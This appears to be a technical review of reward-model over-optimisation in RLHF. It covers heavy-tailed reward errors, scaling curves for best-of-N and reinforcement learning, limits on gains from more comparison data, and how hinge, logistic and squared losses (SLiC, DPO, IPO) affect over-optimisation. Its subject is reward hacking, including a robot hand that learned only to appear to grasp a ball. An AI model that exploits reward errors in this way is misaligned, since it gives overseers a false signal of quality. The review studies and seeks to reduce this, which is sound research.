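With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. Raising their frequency to 1 in 100 increases the average error by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the frequency of errors above 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0024. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, each of these changes would require a divergence of about 10.

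Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors give the proxy reward any heavy-tailed distribution while true quality is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no improvement in quality, even with a KL divergence from the original model close to zero. A KL penalty cannot rule these policies out, however large its coefficient β is.

Training will not necessarily end up there. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, possibly along with quality. They expect failure to be more likely when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this kind of failure. They also proved that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as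 the penalty is relaxed.

The two open reward models they tested look mostly light-tailed. Scores for text generated by a chat model were roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best ones in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. They could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

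#### When errors depend on quality

Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation with reward models of much the same kind, so heavy tails are probably not the whole explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models are not independent of quality, and they give an example in which light-tailed errors cause trouble for this reason. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for answers with a quality between −1 and 1. Those have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an answer with a quality of 10. Average quality therefore stops improving. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better of the middling answers need a smaller error to reach the threshold.)

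The outcome is worse if large errors mainly affect poor answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed example in which the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold falls from 1 to its minimum of 0 as the threshold rises. Quality falls faster when the tail is lighter. Answers that score above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001 if one error in 10,000 exceeds 100, but about 0.000001 if only one in a million does. The thickness of the tail alone therefore does not determine how harmful optimisation will be.

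### When an imperfect score still helps

In the thousand-answer example, stopping at N = 31 nearly doubles the average quality. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N works well more generally if the reference policy covers good answers and N is well chosen. If the better policy makes no answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does, choosing N close to C · log(R/ε) keeps the regret to about √(C · ε² · log(R/ε)), nearly the best any method can guarantee. For example, if the better policy chooses at random from the best tenth of the thousand answers, C is 10 and N is about 35, ignoring constants. In practice the error is unknown and the right N may differ from prompt to prompt, so developers cannot easily tell where to stop.

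*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats Skalse and colleagues' definition as too restrictive. It requires only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and it defines hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below the base policy's. The paper proves that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy gives a lower bound on the true improvement. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. The penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a policy makes rare answers common. Moving all the probability onto one of a thousand equally likely answers gives a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999.

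Some scoring errors do little harm because of how reinforcement learning changes a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the standard approach for language models. In these methods, an answer's direct effect on each update is proportional to its current probability and to the difference between its score and the policy's average score. If an answer's score is wrong but still below average, the answer therefore usually becomes less likely. A wrong score for a very improbable answer has almost no effect.

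Their proofs assume a simple policy with fixed features, exact gradients and a single prompt. The protection for improbable answers also weakens exponentially as training goes on. If feature vectors have length at most 1, scores are wrong by at most 1 and training lasts one unit of time, the theorem limits the change in the policy to 1% only when the wrongly scored answers start with a combined probability below about one in a million. The worthless answer in the earlier example has a probability of one in a thousand, well above that limit.

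Some reward errors even speed up learning. If a mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, training can stall on it for a long time. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. Training on these true rewards first concentrated the policy on the mediocre answer. When that answer was wrongly given −1, the policy went directly to the best one.

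They used these findings to adjust ranking accuracy so that a misordered pair no longer counted as an error if the worse answer scored below the policy's average. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to provide the gold reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

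## How soon does over-optimisation set in, and how much does more comparison data help?

In the thousand-answer example, best-of-N peaked near N = 31 because one answer in a thousand had a badly wrong score. Nobody knows how many answers a real reward model badly misscores, so researchers have to find the peak by experiment. Stiennon and colleagues did so by training summarisation policies against an early reward model with a range of KL penalties and having labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

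Every point on such a curve requires many human judgments, so measuring how the peak moves with reward model size or the amount of data would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using their gold reward model instead.

### Two curves and their peaks

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

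They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance, d = √KL. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy erode it. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Both coefficients depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

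The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

With best-of-N, the policy's true reward falls back to its starting value at twice the distance at which it peaked, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it falls back to that value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

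Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold reward then peaks at a distance of 2 (a KL divergence of 4, or an N of about 150), where it is 1 standard deviation above its starting point. Halving β doubles the gain at the peak and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 16, which would take an N of about 24 million. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore keep best-of-N from reaching the point of over-optimisation in practice.

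The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope, but it was much worse at predicting results at larger distances.

### Measuring the distance

Gao and colleagues' formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N assumes that no answers tie or repeat. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has a u below t only if all N do, which has probability t^N, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer by N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

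KL = log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because log u averages −1/N for the best of N draws.

Many researchers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, whereas the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N draws are unlikely to repeat an answer, as with most long answers.

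OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before over-optimisation began to lower true quality. Best-of-N would need an N of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

However, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N in Gao and colleagues' experiments, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. The two methods looked more alike at the same proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold reward.

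Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the largest possible gain in the optimised reward. For the best KL-regularised policy π, it is

gain = penalty weight × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence is σ√(2 · KL), which explains why the curves are at first roughly proportional to √KL. For other distributions with similarly light tails, this formula gives only an upper limit. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the largest possible gain, while two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. Some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from changes that do not raise the reward.

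Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, the size of the policy and the size of the proxy. A stronger penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance, so its effect was much like stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which made the peak later and higher. Researchers have also tried to move the peak with ensembles and pessimistic scoring. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

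### What a gold model can represent

A gold model shows how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels. It can reveal errors caused by limited data or unfamiliar answers, but not cases where the labellers preferred the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those judgments would have scored the trick highly, so it would have counted as a success in the experiment.

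The gold model is also learned, so it can be wrong about unusual answers. In these experiments it had the same architecture as the proxies. If the gold model and the proxies shared some errors, a policy could exploit those errors without lowering the gold reward, and over-optimisation would appear to start later than it did.

The gold model's labels also never contradicted one another, because they all followed from a single score. They contained none of the cycles or minority votes that can make the best order under the hinge loss differ from the best order under the logistic loss. An experiment that compared the two losses on such labels would therefore probably understate any difference between them.

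*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tests for over-optimisation without paying for new human labels. It divides the existing comparisons in half, trains a reward model on each half, then trains policies against one model and scores them with the other. The two scores diverged as the reward rose, which suggests that the policies were exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust. As the paper acknowledges, the test misses any errors the two models share.

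### More comparisons, slowly diminishing returns

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of human comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. They used between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues measured gold reward as well as accuracy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Repeating the same comparisons helped very little. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. α and β did not change with the amount of data in any simple way, so Gao and colleagues could not offer a formula for the relationship.

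Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}). Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

#### The model

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large collection of possible answers. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of the answers suitable, each with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of their rewards or of the prompt, and the reference policy also chooses without knowledge of the rewards. Under these assumptions, any policy that stays within a KL divergence of K satisfies

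average gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

For example, suppose that 1% of answers suit any given prompt. With no limit on K, the gain is at most 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum by just over a third. If K is only 3, the maximum is 2.4σ in both cases.

#### Why the bound holds

The proof treats the two limits separately. The first part uses a standard inequality, which states that the average of any quantity f under the optimised policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues let f be t times an answer's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. Because the reference policy ignores the rewards, the second term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

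gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) had already established this bound for rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The second part depends on the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which 2pM suit the prompt on average. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy can therefore do no better on average than to pick the best suitable answer among those compared. The highest of n normally distributed rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. Allowing for the varying number of suitable answers gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

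Neither part depends on how the developer turns the comparisons into a score. The same bound applies to a score trained with the hinge loss, one trained with the logistic loss, and a policy that uses the comparisons without any score. The second part would still hold if the data included the exact gold reward of every compared answer. Within this model, a better loss cannot raise the ceiling, although a poor one can leave a policy well below it.

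Aouad and colleagues also show that it is possible to get close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which uses at most M comparisons. If the labels are free of noise, this reveals the complete order of these answers. Within any KL limit of at least log 2, the policy can then draw a random subset of the suitable ones, of a size the limit allows, and choose the best. For large M and K, this achieves a gain of about

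σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2.

No comparisons conflict in this construction, so a hinge-trained score that could give each answer any value would recover the complete order and do just as well. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, Aouad and colleagues rank the answers by the share of comparisons each one wins. The logistic loss produces the same ranking when every pair is compared equally often, but the hinge loss may not, because it can tie answers that won different numbers of comparisons. The proof therefore does not guarantee the same gain for the hinge loss.

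#### What the model leaves out

Developers train a reward model mainly to learn from some answers how to score others. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the two answers it contains. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Real reward models can score answers that nobody has compared, so the theorem does not strictly limit what they can gain.

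The bound also levels off as K increases, while measured gold rewards often fall. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, this means increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. However, their construction needs N to grow only with the square root of M, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. The theory is therefore too imprecise for a developer to use in deciding where to stop.

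### Testing the rate

Aouad and colleagues tested whether real reward models improve at the predicted rate, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They had a 4-billion-parameter chat model answer each of 1,000 prompts 600 times, then paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They then used the logistic loss to train proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

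The test consisted of 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, the researchers tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted this peak with a + b · f(M) for four functions f. For best-of-N, the table shows each fit's R², the share of the variation it explains.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
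| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Without noise, R² for √log M was 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest. For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. They also repeated the tests by reweighting all 8,192 answers as an ideal KL-regularised policy would, instead of choosing one, and the results were similar.

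These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. √log M fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies, trained without noise. The two functions are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost linear in log M over this range.

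Either way, progress is slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add 9%. To double √log M from its starting value would take about 130 billion comparisons. (The gain itself need not grow by the same percentages, because the fitted formula includes a constant a.)

The experiment's design makes the rate hard to interpret. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one step and the largest 500. Part of the improvement may have come from longer training rather than more information, although Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that extra steps alone do not help much. The datasets also grew only by adding prompts, so the results do not show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. Finally, the researchers used the gold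 reward to find the best N. Developers have no gold reward, so they would probably choose an N that is too low or too high and fall short of the measured peaks.

The theory's assumptions did not hold exactly. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold rewards were not normally distributed, with more very low scores than very high ones. The formula fitted anyway, which is encouraging, but the mismatch makes the theorem a less certain explanation of the fit. All the labels came from a gold model rather than human raters, and every result came from selecting or reweighting answers that the reference policy had already generated. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and real policy training next.

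### When the policy itself changes

Training a policy can lead it to answers that the reference policy would almost never write, so where the comparisons come from may matter as much as how many there are. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and training a new reward model in each of k rounds. If every round covers a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gold reward is

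k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new comparisons therefore add βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a gold model as the labeller. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy with 410 million parameters, and each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round. For most methods the improvements became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. These diminishing returns match the formula at least in direction, if not necessarily in size.

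Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave by far the best results. The last model had four times as many comparisons as the first, so the benefit may have come partly from having more data and partly from including the policy's newer answers.

More training on comparisons can make a reward model less useful for training a policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories and used their verdicts to train story-writing policies. A larger judge, trained on votes from Reddit, provided the gold ratings. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on a chess-style Elo scale. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the same judge before the judge had been trained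 on any comparisons. Some versions of the judge saved partway through its training also produced better policies than the final version, which was more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs.

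## Do models trained with the hinge loss over-optimise less?

Gao et al. and Aouad et al. trained their reward models with the logistic loss, so we cannot tell from their curves whether the hinge loss would have delayed the peak. It plausibly might have, because the logistic loss keeps widening the score gap on comparisons that the model already orders correctly, whereas the hinge loss stops once the gap reaches 1. If over-optimisation comes from exaggerated scores, the hinge loss should reduce it.

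Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, observed this exaggeration of score gaps in two reward models with 3 billion parameters, both trained with the logistic loss. A reward model can widen a score gap by lengthening its head's weight vector or by moving the two answers' hidden representations further apart. The weight vector's length stayed near its initial value of 1, while the distance between the representations grew throughout training and varied increasingly between comparisons. Hong and colleagues think this uneven growth is a major cause of over-optimisation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) similarly attributes over-optimisation to predicted preferences that approach certainty.

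However, large scores do no harm by themselves. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and in KL-regularised training a larger β can offset their size. To reduce over-optimisation, the hinge loss would have to change the order of the answers or the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. It also applies only to the training comparisons, so it does not prevent an unfamiliar answer from scoring 20 when all the familiar ones score between 0 and 2.

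### Ranking accuracy

The most direct comparison of the two losses in large reward models measured accuracy. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the 27-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 on about 80,000 comparisons with each of eight losses. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers that reports accuracy in four categories and the average of the four. One category, "Chat Hard", contains pairs in which the worse answer is also fairly good.

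| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
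| Squared, with a margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Most of these are variants of the logistic loss. The temperature version divides the score gap by a constant, the focal losses give less weight to pairs that the model already orders confidently, and the tempered version replaces the logarithm with a power. The squared loss penalises score gaps both above and below a fixed margin. Cross-entropy, the only loss to do much worse than the rest, treats each answer separately, pushing preferred answers towards high scores and the others towards low ones.

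The model trained with the hinge loss scored half a point lower than the one trained with the logistic loss, a difference of roughly 15 of the 2,985 pairs. It did slightly better on safety and reasoning and worse on both kinds of chat. Liu and colleagues reported one score for each loss and didn't estimate how much scores vary between runs, so the difference could easily be noise.

RewardBench's maintainers warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with the benchmark's. The loss comparison appears to include these prompts, since its logistic figures exactly match the original model's. When the researchers removed the affected comparisons and retrained with the logistic loss, the score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Leaked test prompts would normally inflate a score, so the overlap probably did not help the model. But removing about 6% of the data changed the score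 as much as switching from the hinge loss to the logistic loss did.

The training data was unlikely to reveal problems with the hinge loss. Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons came from Magpie, a collection in which another reward model had scored five answers to each prompt and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. Because a single model gave the scores, these comparisons cannot contradict one another, and pairing the extremes leaves out the close calls. This part of the data also had only two answers per prompt, so a model trained with the hinge loss had little opportunity to give unequal answers the same score.

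Accuracy on RewardBench cannot settle the question of over-optimisation, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues raised their score to 96.8 with further changes to the data, but said it was unclear whether such high scores reflected overfitting or a better signal for RLHF.

*SoliReward* (2025) reports a case in which two objectives gave similar accuracy but different results after optimisation. It compares a video reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with one whose loss also allowed for ties. The second led to better videos when the researchers used it to train a video generator. They trained the generator on each video's advantage within a group:

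advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

With this method, multiplying every score by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, but raising only the top score increases its advantage. If four videos score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best has an advantage of 1.34. If its score rises to 10, its advantage rises to 1.70. *SoliReward* attributes over-optimisation to the larger advantages that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave top-ranked videos. This supports the idea that the training objective can affect over-optimisation through the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, though the evidence does not involve a hinge loss.

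### Scores without a fixed range

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) also compared training objectives, again without a hinge loss. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and had separately said which of two answers they preferred and how strongly, so the researchers could train a 70-billion-parameter model on either kind of judgment of the same answers. They had 6,766 training comparisons.

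A model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The plain Bradley–Terry loss and a version with margins based on preference strength both gave 91.5, while multiplying the loss by that strength gave 92.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than making full use of the annotations, including preference strength. Their results show that the way preference strength is used also matters, since adding margins did not improve on the plain loss.

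The researchers built their best reward model by taking the one trained on ratings and training it further with the strength-weighted loss. They then extrapolated the resulting change in its weights, which raised its RewardBench score to 94.1. The model gave the benchmark's answers scores from −33.50 to 2.65, a much wider range than the original scale of 0 to 4. If a wide range of scores were enough to ruin optimisation, this should have been a poor reward model to train against.

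Wang and colleagues used the reward model to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4-Turbo, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. With PPO and the same reward model, the score rose only to 58.6. The choice of algorithm therefore affected this score far more than any choice of loss had affected accuracy. But the researchers used another benchmark to help choose which version of the policy to keep, so these results do not show how the policy would have performed with more training.

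### One score, three losses

Direct alignment allows a closer test of the hinge loss, because researchers can change the loss and leave everything else as it was. It starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. This policy makes each answer's probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + an amount that depends only on the prompt.

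The last term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the score gap becomes

score gap = β · (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the other answer),

where the log-ratio is log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. One can put this gap into any pairwise loss and train the policy to reduce it, with no separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) uses the logistic loss, Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss and Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss.

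The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider. A negative number means that it pulls the gap back.

| Method | Loss | Push at a gap of 0 | Just above 1 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−gap)) | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − gap) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (gap − 1)² | 2 | about 0 | −4 |

The losses differ most when all the labels for a pair agree, which is always the case when a pair has only one label. Widening the gap then always lowers DPO's loss, so DPO has no best gap. SLiC's loss is lowest at any gap of at least 1, and IPO's is lowest only at a gap of exactly 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to DPO's tendency to overfit in this situation.

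A policy with a gap of 1 can still be far from the reference policy. For the gap to reach 1, the odds of the preferred answer against the other must grow by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5, 22,000 when β is 0.1, and 2.7 × 10^43 when β is 0.01. With a small β, the hinge loss may therefore stop much too late to keep the policy near its starting point.

### The experiment with Reddit summaries

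Rafailov and colleagues compared the three losses in 2024. They first trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained each model on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using each loss with seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset. The win rate, which is the share of the model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred, served as the gold reward.

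With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with the largest model. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately with every loss.

When β allowed the policy to move a long way, the win rate peaked after about 25% of a single pass through the data, then fell as training continued and the KL divergence grew. Repeated training on the same comparisons cannot explain the decline, because it began before the model had seen most of them.

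This is the best available evidence on the hinge loss, and it counts against the hypothesis. But it is not precise enough to show that DPO and SLiC are equivalent. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, and again found over-optimisation with both DPO and SLiC.

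The evidence for IPO is weaker, and the second check did not include it. In the main experiment, IPO usually ended at a lower KL divergence than the other methods for the same β, but a given β does not constrain the policy equally under different losses. The definition of IPO also varies. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) sets the target for the difference in log-ratios at 1/(2β), half the target implied by Rafailov and colleagues' formula. Comparing win rates at the same KL divergence is fairer, but IPO's runs covered a smaller range of KL divergences, so their win rates may have declined less partly because the policies had not moved as far from the reference policy.

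Rafailov and colleagues found that d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted their win rates well. Gao and colleagues had used this formula for reinforcement learning. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, essentially the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the first formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, but they show little about the exact shape of the curve.

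In this experiment too, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to over-optimisation. With DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate had little or no relation to how accurately its implied score ranked pairs of responses. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

Length does not fully explain the over-optimisation either. Policies trained in this way often learn to write longer answers because labellers tend to prefer them. Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the correction only changed the curve and did not remove the hump.

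### Many policies with the same loss

A loss that stops at a gap of 1 can still fail to hold the policy in place because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two comparisons, both between the first answer and the second. A labeller preferred the first answer in one comparison and the second in the other, and nobody has judged the third.

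The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that chooses each of them half the time meets this condition, and so does one that gives the third answer almost all the probability and splits the rest equally between the first two. Both policies have the same loss, even though the second nearly always gives an answer that no labeller has seen.

IPO allows the same freedom. The hinge loss allows more, because the losses on the two opposing comparisons add up to 2 for any gap between −1 and 1. The first two answers therefore need not be equally likely, and with β = 0.1, one could be up to 22,000 times as likely as the other without increasing the loss.

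The argument becomes general if we write each comparison as a vector with an entry for every possible answer: 1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The loss depends only on the score gaps that these vectors define. There are far more possible answers than comparisons, so a policy can change in many ways without changing any of those gaps. Some of those changes move probability from answers in the data to answers outside it.

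Better coverage would remove much of this freedom. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best policy when every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the comparisons. The hinge loss lacks this guarantee because its average can be flat over a range of gaps. Even with full coverage, many policies can tie for best when two answers are evenly matched. No dataset comes close to covering all the answers a language model could write, so the problem remains for all three losses.

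Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training finds these bad solutions, using a small neural network that made three choices in a row. Each choice had three options, so the network could produce 27 sequences. They first trained it on three example sequences, then applied direct alignment with a single comparison. Under all three losses, the network tended to move a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, and the sequences in the comparison often became less likely. The results varied considerably between runs of DPO, as one would expect if many solutions fit equally well. A single comparison is an extreme case, but the experiment shows that the drift can occur without anything peculiar to language models.

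The argument explains why stopping at a margin may offer little protection, but not why IPO did better than SLiC. Fixing the gap at exactly 1, as IPO does, also leaves the probability of unseen answers unconstrained.

### Would a penalty on both sides help?

One possible explanation is that IPO narrows a gap that has grown too wide, while SLiC only stops widening it. Rafailov and colleagues' experiment did not isolate the effect of this narrowing.

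Score gaps can grow beyond the margin because comparisons share the same weights. Suppose a score is the length of an answer multiplied by a single weight, w. If the preferred answer is 5 units longer than the other in one comparison and 1 unit longer in another, the gaps are 5w and w. Training with the hinge loss raises w until the smaller gap reaches the margin of 1, which makes the larger gap 5. With the squared loss, w settles at 0.23, giving gaps of 1.15 and 0.23. With the logistic loss, w grows without limit.

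In this example, the hinge loss on the first comparison reaches zero early, but training on the second comparison keeps changing the weight they share. In direct alignment with β = 0.1, a gap of 5 would multiply the odds between two answers by about 5 × 10²¹, compared with about 100,000 for a gap of 1.15. A language model's comparisons share billions of weights, so such overshoot could be common.

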